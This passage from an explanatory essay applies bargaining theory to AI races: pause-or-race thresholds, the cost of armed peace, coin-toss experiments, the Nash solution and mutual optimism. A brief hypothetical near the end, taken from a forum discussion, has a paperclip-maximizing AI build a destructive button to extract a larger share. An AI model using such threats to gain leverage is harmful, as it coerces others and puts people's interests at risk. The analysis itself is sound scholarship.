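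Tan studies a single final decision to deploy, but danger can have the opposite effect when rivals choose their speed along the way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

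### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a country would pause its work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or race. A country that pauses can still win later, and does so safely. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

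A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the loser shares in the benefits. In a catastrophe, both countries lose R, which can be much larger than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors did not allow a catastrophe to be that much worse than losing.

The formulas give two thresholds for R when the countries are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and both countries are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each wins half the time. A country that races against a paused rival wins about 82 percent of the time, so it gains by racing unless R is at least 1.6. When R is between 1.6 and about 8.9, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Above about 8.9, a country prefers to pause even if its rival races.

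If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is far ahead, it may want to pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The model includes the losses from skipped safety work and shared catastrophe but leaves out wasted spending and war. Even so, evenly matched countries always do better by pausing together. If R, the size of the catastrophe, is zero, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each country and a joint race 0.425, since the winner loses the prize 15 percent of the time. If R is 1, the race is worth only 0.275. Whether the countries would keep a pause without enforcement depends on R, but there is always a pause that both prefer to racing.

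### When only one side fears catastrophe

These calculations use the danger as the countries see it, because a danger affects their choices only if they believe in it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments take the danger more seriously than they used to, citing the safety institutes that several have set up and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which excludes the possibility that everyone loses the race.

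Suppose the fight in the running example also carries a 30 percent risk that both sides lose everything. A side that believes this values the fight at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, while a side that thinks the risk is zero still values it at 0.4.

| Who believes in the risk | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Range for A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
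| Only A | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.60 |
| Neither side | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

If neither side believes in the catastrophe, it doesn't widen the bargaining range, even if it is real. If only A believes in it, the range widens, but every added deal gives A less than 0.4. A government that fears losing control of AI may therefore have to accept worse terms from one that doesn't.

Disbelief is more likely to prevent a deal when the agreement uses up much of the prize. If monitoring and safety rules take a quarter of it, 0.75 is left to divide. Two worried sides need 0.56 between them, and a worried side and an unworried one need 0.68, so either pair can reach a deal. Two unworried sides need 0.8, which is more than is left, so they would rather race.

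The table also assumes that catastrophe is no worse than losing. Katzke and Futerman describe how a government that regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad might reason. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, it will go ahead. A government that thought extinction much worse could decide not to build. If catastrophe were worth −1 instead of 0, a worried side in the running example would value the contest at −0.02 and would rather give up the whole prize than race for it.

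### The cost of an armed peace

The strongest reason to doubt that a deal would save so much is that, even with a deal, each side may have to keep paying for a frontier AI program just to deter the other if neither trusts the other to stop.

Powell works out when paying for deterrence becomes worse than fighting. Suppose countries A and B have total resources of 1 each year, of which they spend m_A and m_B on arms. A war permanently destroys a fraction d of the resources, but the winner takes everything that remains and no longer needs an army. If both countries care about the distant future almost as much as the present, at least one prefers war when

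d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)g

Here g is a country's chance of winning if it arms for an attack and strikes, minus its chance if its rival does so instead. Even if attacking brings no advantage (g = 0), one country will prefer war if the two together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of all resources (d = 0.2), and each country has half the resources and spends 0.08 of the total on arms each year. Peace leaves each with 0.42 a year. If attacking brings no advantage, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and both prefer peace. If the attacker wins 55 percent of the time, attacking is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and each would rather attack.

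In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, in a letter Powell quotes, that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to do the enemy more harm than the enemy could do in return. Eisenhower seems to have thought this readiness would deter an attack, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start the war at the best moment.

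An armed peace over AI would be dangerous as well as expensive. If each year of racing carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk over twenty years would be about 18 percent, nearly as much as the fight in the running example destroys. Two countries that agreed not to attack each other but kept racing would avoid the destruction of war while still wasting money and skipping safety work.

They would save more by agreeing to slow down as well. In the arms example, if both countries cut their spending in half, peace would be worth 0.46 to each and they would again prefer it to attacking. This assumes the cuts would not make a surprise attack more likely to succeed. That could be a serious problem with AI if a country could restart its program quickly and secretly.

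### What competition might add

Competition can also create value. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a race might deliver some of that value sooner. Rendall and his co-authors accept that rapid growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources and that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements.

These gains reduce the net loss from racing. If a race destroyed 30 percent of the prize but faster progress added 10 percent, the net loss would be 20 percent. If faster progress added more than the race destroyed, the two sides might do better by racing than by sharing a slower project. They could in principle agree to build quickly together, though companies that no longer feared a rival might have less reason to hurry.

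Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead because it could then use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and his co-authors object that China might attack before the United States built superintelligence, and that the US government might not use its lead for safety.

Some races slow down without any agreement. Tan cites research on patent races in which both rivals wait when the technology is very uncertain. Other races continue for decades without ending in war. The United States never launched the attack on the Soviet Union that Eisenhower contemplated, and the two countries later signed arms control agreements. Rendall and his co-authors warn against taking too much comfort in this, because they think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually.

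## Why drawing lots is not the default

Two sides could avoid all the destruction of a fight by holding a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the fight would. Powell argues that both would always prefer the lottery if they could bind themselves to the result.

If u(x) is A's utility from a share x and losing is worth 0, fighting gives A an expected utility of p × u(1 − d), and drawing lots with the same odds gives it p × u(1). The whole prize is worth more to A than what a fight would leave of it, so A prefers drawing lots. The same reasoning applies to B.

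The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility curve, so it also covers risk-seeking agents. Powell applies it to more complicated contests too, including those in which attacking first brings a large advantage. An analyst would work out each side's overall chance of ending up with the prize and use those chances in the draw. In the earlier race between a careless company and a careful one, an even draw would raise the careless company's expected share from 0.35 to 0.5 and the careful one's from 0.45 to 0.5. But both sides have to agree on the odds, which Powell ensures by assuming they have the same information.

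### Prizes that nobody can split

Drawing lots looks most useful when the prize can't be divided. Two governments might share an AI system's computing power and revenue but be unable to divide the final authority to shut it down. If one side must get everything, no possible split falls inside the bargaining range of 0.4 to 0.6, and fighting may seem like the only option.

Fearon accepts that logic but doubts that it explains many wars. One of his examples is the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. Only one prince could be king, but in principle the rivals could have paid each other, traded concessions on other issues or taken turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The Mafia bosses who drew lots for construction contracts likewise found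 a way to compromise, even though only one family could have each contract.

Fearon thinks that domestic politics, more than the nature of the prize, usually rules out drawing lots or taking turns. Alternating kings in Spain would have violated too many conventions to work. A president who proposed to settle control of advanced AI with a coin toss would probably meet similar resistance.

Payment is also a problem when the prize is advanced AI. In the running example, if A takes an indivisible prize worth 1, B will want at least 0.4 in compensation, and A will pay up to 0.6. If the AI is worth far more than everything else the two sides own, A can't pay that much in advance. B would have to trust A to pay later, out of what the AI earns.

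Powell goes further than Fearon and does not count indivisibility as a separate cause of war. He argues that sides that cannot divide a prize can still draw lots for it, so there is always some agreement that both prefer to fighting. This puts him at odds with a growing literature. Hassner, for example, believes that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard argues that whether territory looks indivisible depends on how the sides justify their claims to it. Powell allows that states may bargain harder over such places, but he thinks the real barrier to agreement is that they can't commit to accept losing the draw.

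His proof assumes the sides care only about who ends up with the prize and how much of it survives. But a side might also object to drawing lots. A government that thought it shameful to gamble with a holy site, or with humanity's future, might prefer to fight.

### How much a draw would save

If both sides in the running example are risk-neutral, a binding even draw would save as much as an even split, because each side values either one at 0.5 and fighting at only 0.4.

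For a risk-averse side with u(x) = √x, drawing lots instead of fighting provides only about a fifth of the gain from splitting. The draw raises utility from about 0.45 to 0.5, while a split raises it to 0.71. The draw avoids the destruction of a fight but leaves the risk of getting nothing. Cautious parties would do better to divide whatever they can and draw lots only for the rest.

### A loser with a reason to fight

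Suppose A and B toss a coin for the prize and B loses. B now has nothing, but it could still fight for an expected 0.4. A would have the same reason to fight if it had lost. Unless something binds them to the result, the loser will fight and each side can again expect only 0.4.

An even split is much more stable. Each side holds 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from attacking, so neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as their relative strength stays the same. Drawing lots creates a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

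An outside authority could make the draw final by punishing the losing side if it fights, whether or not it wins the fight. In the running example, the penalty would have to exceed 0.4 to deter a risk-neutral loser. If that side had a 90 percent chance of winning the fight, the penalty would have to exceed 0.72, and no court could impose anything like that on a nuclear-armed state.

The winner could instead give the loser a large enough share to accept the result. If A wins the toss and gives B slightly more than 0.4, B has no reason to fight and A keeps almost 0.6. But then the toss decides only which side gets the better end of the bargaining range. Risk-neutral sides would be just as happy with an equal split, and risk-averse sides would be happier.

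With advanced AI, the loser of the toss might have to decide quickly whether to fight. Suppose the winner could use the AI to raise its chance of winning a fight from 50 to 95 percent. After that, the loser could expect only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 from fighting, and a small penalty would deter it. Before the handover, the loser could still expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the most dangerous time would be just after the toss.

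People honor coin tosses more often than this reasoning predicts. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) put 198 people into pairs that competed for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency, in each of 30 rounds. When a pair fought, both players spent francs they could not recover, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the pair's total spending. In theory each should spend 25 francs, which gives both an even chance of winning and makes fighting worth 50 − 25 = 25 francs on average.

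Before fighting, a pair could see a coin toss that provisionally gave the prize to one player. Either player could reject the result and start a fight. A player who lost the toss and cared only about money should always have rejected it, since accepting paid nothing. The researchers tried three versions of the toss.

| Version of the toss | How often pairs saw it | Losers who accepted it | Rounds without a fight |
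|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | Always | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

These figures exclude the first four rounds and the last one, when behavior was less settled. Losers were most likely to accept the result when both players had paid to see the toss. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the fee discouraged people who would not have honored the result, and that players were more willing to reciprocate after seeing their partner pay. But so few pairs paid that this version led to the most fighting.

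A single contest for control of AI would be harder to settle by lot. In the experiment, the same two people met in every round, so a player who accepted a loss could hope that the partner would do the same later. The Mafia families may have had a similar hope, since there would be other contracts to allocate. Each round of the experiment was also worth only a dollar. A country that lost control of advanced AI would give up far more and have no later round in which to win it back.

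### When one side is stronger

Even if an authority could enforce the result, both sides would first have to agree to the draw. A risk-neutral side refuses an even draw when p(1 − d), its expected share from fighting, is more than 0.5. With d = 0.2, that happens when its chance of winning is above 0.625. A side with a 70 percent chance expects 0.56 from fighting, so it would refuse.

The limit depends on the stronger side's attitude to risk. The table gives the highest chance of winning a fight at which that side would still accept each peaceful option, assuming fighting destroys a fifth of the prize.

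| Utility of the stronger side | Even draw | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, u(x) = x | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Risk-seeking, u(x) = x² | 0.78 | None |

The risk-seeking side has no limit in the last column because it would refuse an even split even in an evenly matched contest. Risk aversion makes the stronger side more willing to split the prize but less willing to toss a coin for it. With the square-root curve, the four-fifths of the prize left after a fight has 89 percent of the utility of the whole, so the stronger side gains little by avoiding the destruction. It would much rather keep its better chance of winning.

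A weighted draw can solve this problem. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight, a draw with the same odds is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B when both are risk-neutral, compared with 0.56 and 0.24 from fighting. Both would gain from any draw that gave A a chance of winning between 56 and 76 percent. But the sides would still have to agree on how strong each is, and a weighted draw is less obviously fair than a coin toss.

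In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested whether stronger contestants refuse a fair toss. This time the toss was binding. If both players agreed to it, the computer awarded the prize of 100 francs and the round ended, but if either refused, they fought. The 180 participants played 30 rounds, changing partners and swapping strong and weak roles halfway through. Some had no toss available, so the researchers could measure how much the toss saved.

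Fighting again meant spending francs to improve the chance of winning, but the stronger player's francs counted four times as much as the weaker player's in the lopsided contest and one and a half times as much in the closer one.

In theory, each player in the lopsided contest should spend 16 francs, and the stronger should win 80 percent of the time. Fighting is then worth 64 francs to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so the stronger should refuse a toss worth 50. In the closer contest, each should spend 24 francs, and the stronger should win 60 percent of the time. Fighting is then worth 36 francs to the stronger and 16 to the weaker, so both should accept the toss. The model predicts that the stronger player will refuse once its francs count about 2.4 times as much as the weaker player's, which gives it a 71 percent chance of winning. This threshold is higher than the 62.5 percent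 in the running example because the contest wastes more of the prize.

| Result when a toss was available | Lopsided contest | Closer contest |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players who chose to fight | 60% | 33% |
| Weaker players who chose to fight | 6% | 13% |
| Rounds with a fight | 63% | 40% |
| Rounds with a fight, in theory | 100% | 0% |

Stronger players refused the toss more often when their advantage was larger, but the difference was much smaller than the model predicts. Making the toss available reduced waste in both contests. Without it, after subtracting what they spent on fighting, the average pair kept 55 of the 100 francs in the lopsided contest and 45 in the closer one. With it, pairs kept about 76 in each.

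Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may have behaved this way because the choice made only about 14 francs' difference to them in either contest. Players also spent more on fighting than they should have. In the lopsided contest without a toss, stronger players earned an average of 55 francs a round, only slightly more than a coin toss is worth, instead of the predicted 64. When a toss was available, they refused it more often as the session went on. A company or country with a large lead in AI might be less hesitant to refuse, because the stakes would be much higher.

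### When a lottery is the right comparison

Lotteries do settle real disputes when the loser can't overturn the result. Kimbrough and colleagues note that some jurisdictions use coin flips to decide tied elections or choose between companies that submitted equal bids for a government contract. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art.

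Kimbrough and colleagues' most famous example is the Oracle at Delphi, whose answers no court enforced. Greek city-states sent representatives to ask the Oracle about political disputes, and the researchers interpret its answers as effectively random. They think the cities obeyed partly because they believed the answers were divine and partly to protect their reputations with one another. The arrangement also depended on a rough balance of power. If Sparta had been much stronger than Athens, it would have had little reason to leave a territorial dispute to the Oracle. By the third century BCE, as Greece became more unified, people consulted the Oracle mainly on religious and personal matters.

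Powell compares a draw to binding arbitration. The parties to a contract dispute would rather arbitrate than pay for a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the decision or go to court anyway. Two AI companies in the same country could sign a contract to draw lots for a block of computing power that only one of them can use, and a court could enforce it. If they failed to negotiate a better arrangement, each could fall back on the draw, so their disagreement point would be 0.5.

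Two great powers have no such court. If their talks over AI fail, they will probably keep racing, and in the running example their disagreement point is 0.4. In intermediate cases, the loser of an even draw would honor it with probability h and otherwise fight, so the draw is worth 0.5h + 0.4(1 − h) to each side. If h is 0.6, the draw is worth 0.46.

For evenly matched, risk-neutral sides whose values conflict completely, the choice of comparison decides whether an even split gains them anything at all.

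A lottery can also serve as a standard of fairness, even if nobody would honor its result. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, as in an earlier example, and offers B 15 percent of the prize. A risk-neutral B should accept, because it expects less from fighting. But an even draw would give B 50 percent on average, so someone who thinks the two sides have equal claims to advanced AI could call the offer unfair. That judgment would not help B get much more, since A would still rather fight than leave B with more than 28 percent.

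## How fighting strength sets the terms of a settlement

If A has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize, both sides prefer a deal to fighting as long as A gets between 72 and 92 percent of the prize. Tomasik points out that any division in this range could be a stable outcome, because once one side firmly demands a share within it, the other can do no better than accept the rest.

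### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A side's gain is how much more utility it gets from the deal than from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail.

Nash derived this rule from three conditions. No available deal should be better for both sides than the one they choose. If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a list, they should still choose it when other deals are removed from the list. He assumed that both sides are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

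If the sides can trade in money and value each dollar equally, the rule gives both the same profit. Two risk-neutral sides dividing a prize are in the same position. When A gets a share x, A's gain over fighting is x − (p − c_A) and B's is (p + c_B) − x. These gains always add up to c_A + c_B, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The solution is therefore the midpoint of the bargaining range:

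x = p + (c_B − c_A)/2

Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and a fight would cause losses of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, so a deal saves 0.4. Each side gains half of that, which gives A 0.7 and B 0.3.

If failed talks led to a binding even lottery instead of a fight, each side could expect 0.5 without a deal, and the solution would give each 0.5. A's fallback is 0.5 in both cases, so A gets 0.2 more under the threat of a fight only because a fight would be so bad for B.

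When fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize whoever wins, the formula becomes x = (1 − d)p + d/2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe this as a weighted average of A's chance of winning and an equal split. A side with a 90 percent chance of winning gets 82 percent of the prize if fighting would destroy a fifth of it, but only 70 percent if fighting would destroy half. More destruction helps the weaker side here because the stronger side is more likely to end up with the damaged prize.

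The terms also depend on what each side can offer. In a version of Tomasik's race in which the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives them a utility of about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain 14 over racing and the ecologists 8, because the ecologists lose little by making small concessions. Tomasik also imagines a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple-making agent could then demand more than its one-third share of resources in return for putting some paperclips inside its staples.

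### Why caution weakens a bargainer

Risk aversion makes a deal easier to reach but worsens the cautious side's terms. Suppose A has the square-root utility curve, B is risk-neutral, and both get nothing if talks fail. If x is A's share, the Nash solution maximizes √x × (1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so A gets one-third and B gets two-thirds.

Moving from there to an equal split would raise A's utility by about 22 percent, from 0.58 to 0.71, but lower B's by 25 percent, from 0.67 to 0.50, so the product of their gains would fall. In general, a side's risk aversion improves its opponents' position, a result that *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) calls well known.

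The same thing happens when failed talks lead to an evenly matched fight that destroys a fifth of the prize. The side with square-root utility gets about 0.385 of the prize in a deal with a risk-neutral rival. It accepts this share because it is certain, even though fighting would win it 0.4 on average. So a developer that trained an AI to be risk-averse would also make it a weaker negotiator.

Risk aversion can improve a side's terms when the deal is risky. Suppose each side keeps a share of 0.4 for certain if talks fail, but a deal carries a one-in-ten chance that B will cheat and leave A with nothing. The smallest promised share A would accept is about 0.44 if A is risk-neutral, and about 0.49 if A is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share.

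### Building strength before the talks

Nash's 1950 theory covers only situations where neither person can affect the other without consent, such as barter. That excludes rivals who can attack each other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where the sides can make threats.

In the formula for risk-neutral sides, A gains 0.05 of the prize for every 0.1 that it adds to B's cost of fighting or removes from its own. B gains in the same way, so if it could cut its cost from 0.3 to 0.1 by moving its data centers underground, its share would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. B would be willing to spend almost 0.1 of the prize on the move, even if the data centers worked no better underground.

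Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate how much such preparations can waste. In their model, each side divides its resources between weapons and useful goods, and the prize is both sides' goods combined. In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. The table shows the results of their formulas for two sides that start with 100 units each.

| How the dispute ends | Each side's weapons, d = 0.2 | Each side's goods, d = 0.2 | Each side's weapons, d = 0.5 | Each side's goods, d = 0.5 |
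|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 50 | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Deal that follows the chances of winning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deal at the Nash solution | 44 | 56 | 33 | 67 |

If neither side armed, each would have 100 units. When fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the Nash solution leaves each side 16 units better off than fighting does, but each has still spent 44 units on weapons it never uses. The two sides can't simply agree to disarm, because in the model nobody can enforce a contract about weapons, and a side with a few weapons would defeat a side with none.

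Companies can waste resources in the same way without violence. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) applies this kind of model to lobbying and lawsuits, where rivals spend money to persuade officials and judges. Two AI companies that settle a patent dispute may still have paid heavily for lawyers, because the terms depend on who would have won in court. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that legal protection, capable government and social norms can greatly reduce such costs.

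A different rule for dividing the prize might reduce spending on weapons. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two sides that want the same land, with each additional piece worth less to them than the last. One rule gives both sides equal gains over fighting. Another, "equal sacrifice", makes both sides give up the same amount from the most each could get without driving its rival to fight. Weapons affect the terms less directly under equal sacrifice, so the sides have less reason to buy them.

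Two identical sides each get half the land under either rule, but they spend less on weapons under equal sacrifice, so both end up better off. Anbarci and colleagues infer that diplomats who condemn threats may help maintain a useful norm, even if their own countries are armed. The benefit is less certain when the sides are very unequal or the land matters little to them, because there may then be no rule that is best for both. It also depends on each additional piece of land being worth less than the last. In the risk-neutral example above, where this isn't so, equal sacrifice would give A the same 0.7.

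Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two countries that dispute a resource and have trade that a war would interrupt. If the gains from trade are large enough, at least one rule for dividing the resource lets the countries settle without arming, but the Nash bargaining solution always leads to some arming.

### Parties who are good at conflict

In *Prefer Peace*, the economist Robin Hanson claims that every side can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2009) asked whether some people have a comparative advantage in conflict, meaning they are better at fighting relative to the other things they could do, and added that one willing combatant can start a fight.

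Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how one side can gain an advantage in fighting. Suppose two sides are equally good at making weapons, but one is four times as productive at making useful goods. The less productive side gives up fewer goods for each weapon it makes, so it builds twice as many weapons as the other side and has a two-thirds chance of winning.

Hanson replied that for any conflict, there is still some deal that every party would prefer, though deals are not always enforceable and a party may have to threaten conflict to get the best terms. The bargaining model supports his claim that such a deal exists. A side that is better at fighting gets a larger share, but it still has no reason to refuse every deal.

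In a comment on Hanson's post, a reader raised a harder case, in which an armed thief has a great advantage over the victim. The reader noted that even a 95 percent chance that a deal will be honored may be too low for a side that would lose very little by fighting. If the thief would lose only 3 percent of his expected gain by fighting, a 5 percent risk of losing everything through a broken deal is worse.

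A deal can be better than war for both sides and still be deeply unjust. When a reader of Caplan's post asked what a compromise between European settlers and Native Americans would have looked like, another replied that Native Americans would have been better off giving up most of their land if they had been guaranteed the rest.

### Should strength count?

Tomasik holds that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". He acknowledges that this conflicts with common intuitions about fairness and democracy, but sees no way to avoid it. Even if a group cares about everyone equally, stronger groups will still get more of what they want.

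Tomasik counts a side's potential power as well as its present power. He would not settle early for small concessions on wild-animal suffering, because he expects the movement against it to grow. He compares the choice to a startup deciding whether to sell. But waiting can backfire, as it did when Groupon rejected $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

In another of his examples, a farmer believes that African Americans should be slaves. A compromise with the farmer would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because slavery's opponents are so much more powerful. But dividing influence by power would have favored slaveholders when they held most of the power, so that rule can't be what makes the outcome right.

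Someone who thinks the parties have equal claims could insist on equal shares. Philosophers have argued about bargaining and fairness since at least 1954, when Richard Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem to argue for a particular way of dividing things fairly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). In his example, two men called Luke and Matthew must reach an agreement, and the Nash solution gives Luke a share of 1/14 and Matthew 13/14, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

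Another standard comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Binmore (2007) notes that it would seem to these people as if a lottery decided who gets the advantages. They would therefore be wary of rules that neglect whoever comes last.

This argument gives little reason to prefer an equal split to one where A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. A risk-neutral person with an even chance of being A or B would be indifferent between the two, and one with square-root utility would only slightly prefer the equal split (an expected utility of 0.71 against 0.69). The case for equality is stronger if an equal split also removes the incentive to arm, since there is then more to share.

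Equal shares may also be hard to maintain, since a strong enough side would rather fight than accept half. In the same case, A already expects 0.5 from fighting, so it would refuse half if it became any stronger.

Experiments by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) partly support Tomasik's view. When players chose their own demands, their settlements reflected their unequal fighting strength, and greater inequality made fighting more likely. When a mediator proposed the terms, the balance of power did not affect how often they fought.

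But power may not always determine the terms. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies societies in which people can defy a norm and impose a different outcome, but only at a cost. Depending on how those costs work, the easiest norm to sustain may be the Nash solution or an equal split of the money. If countries or companies could make it costly enough to defy an equal-split norm, even a strong party might follow it.

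### Refusing to reward threats

A narrower objection is that threats should not affect the settlement, though strength may. In the case above, A could then receive 0.6, its chance of winning, but not the extra 0.1 it would get because a fight would hurt B more.

In an online forum discussion about AI systems merging their goals instead of fighting, one participant argued that the merged system would give more weight to paperclips if the AI that wanted them had a button that could destroy half of what the other side valued. Another participant thought such bargaining was almost impossible to predict, partly because each AI might exaggerate its power.

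Suppose that without the button, each side would get 0.5 if talks failed. With it, the paperclip AI would still get 0.5, but the other side would get only 0.25. The Nash bargaining solution then gives the AI 0.625 and the other side 0.375. Building the button therefore gains the AI an eighth of the prize, even though the button can only destroy.

If the other side could commit in advance to ignoring the button, the AI would have no reason to build it. But if the AI built it anyway and pressed it, the other side would get 0.25 instead of the 0.375 it could have got by giving in. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to prevent the threat.

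The AI might also be bluffing, since pressing the button would gain it nothing once talks had failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015) find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's original one-off setting.

Disagreement about fairness can prevent a deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* raises the concern that AI systems trained separately may follow incompatible norms for settling bargaining problems. If A's system insisted on the power-weighted 0.7 and B's on an equal 0.5, their demands would add up to 1.2. They would then fight, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, even though accepting either demand would have left both sides at least as well off as fighting.

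## When both sides expect to win

Rivals who agree about what would be fair can still fight if they disagree about who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", a claim that Fearon examines. Political scientists call this mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If both sides in Fearon's $100 example felt certain of winning, each would expect $80 after paying the $20 cost of fighting, and no division of the $100 gives both that much.

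Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b be B's estimate of its own. If both sides are risk-neutral and expect a fight to destroy a fraction d of the prize, A will accept no less than a(1 − d) and B no less than b(1 − d). The bargaining range vanishes when these demands add up to more than the whole prize:

(a + b)(1 − d) > 1

Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, as in the running example (d = 0.2), each side demands at least 0.56 of the prize, and no split satisfies both. If fighting would destroy 0.3 of it, each demands only 0.49, which leaves a narrow range of deals around an equal split. When d = 0.2, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates add up to no more than 1.25.

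Risk-averse sides can be more confident of winning and still find a split that both prefer to fighting. A side with square-root utility that gives itself a 70 percent chance would accept as little as 0.7² × 0.8 = 0.392 of the prize. Two such sides could agree on any split that gives each between 0.392 and 0.608, a slightly wider range than for risk-neutral sides who know the odds are even. The table shows how much of the prize a fight must destroy before two equally confident sides can find a split that both prefer to fighting.

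| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | Risk-seeking, u(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any amount | Nothing | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | Nothing | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in February 1904 after the two countries failed to agree over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that chose war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 95 percent, the two estimates added up to 145 percent. Risk-neutral sides could then have settled only if they expected the war to destroy more than 31 percent of what was at stake.

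Neither Japan nor Russia wanted war for its own sake. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, and the Tsar and his advisers saw an Asian war as an expensive distraction. They still made no real concessions, because they believed Japan would not dare to attack a much stronger power. Japan's far better intelligence service gave it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own largely untested army. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had much idea of this improvement. Japan won the war the following year.

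Japan's leaders thought their odds were about even, so mutual optimism does not require both sides to be confident. But Japan is not a pure example of mutual optimism, because the chief of staff's estimate assumed that Japan would strike at once. A large advantage from striking first can make a deal hard to keep even when both sides agree about their strength.

### Can rational rivals agree to disagree?

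Blainey blamed such disagreements on moods with no basis in fact, so his theory treats war as irrational. Fearon considers two other sources. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same complicated evidence, or one side may know something that the other doesn't. Only private information fits a strict definition of rationality. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an uncertain event. The probabilities they would share before either learned anything private are called a "common prior".

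The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If A stays confident after hearing that B is confident, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't.

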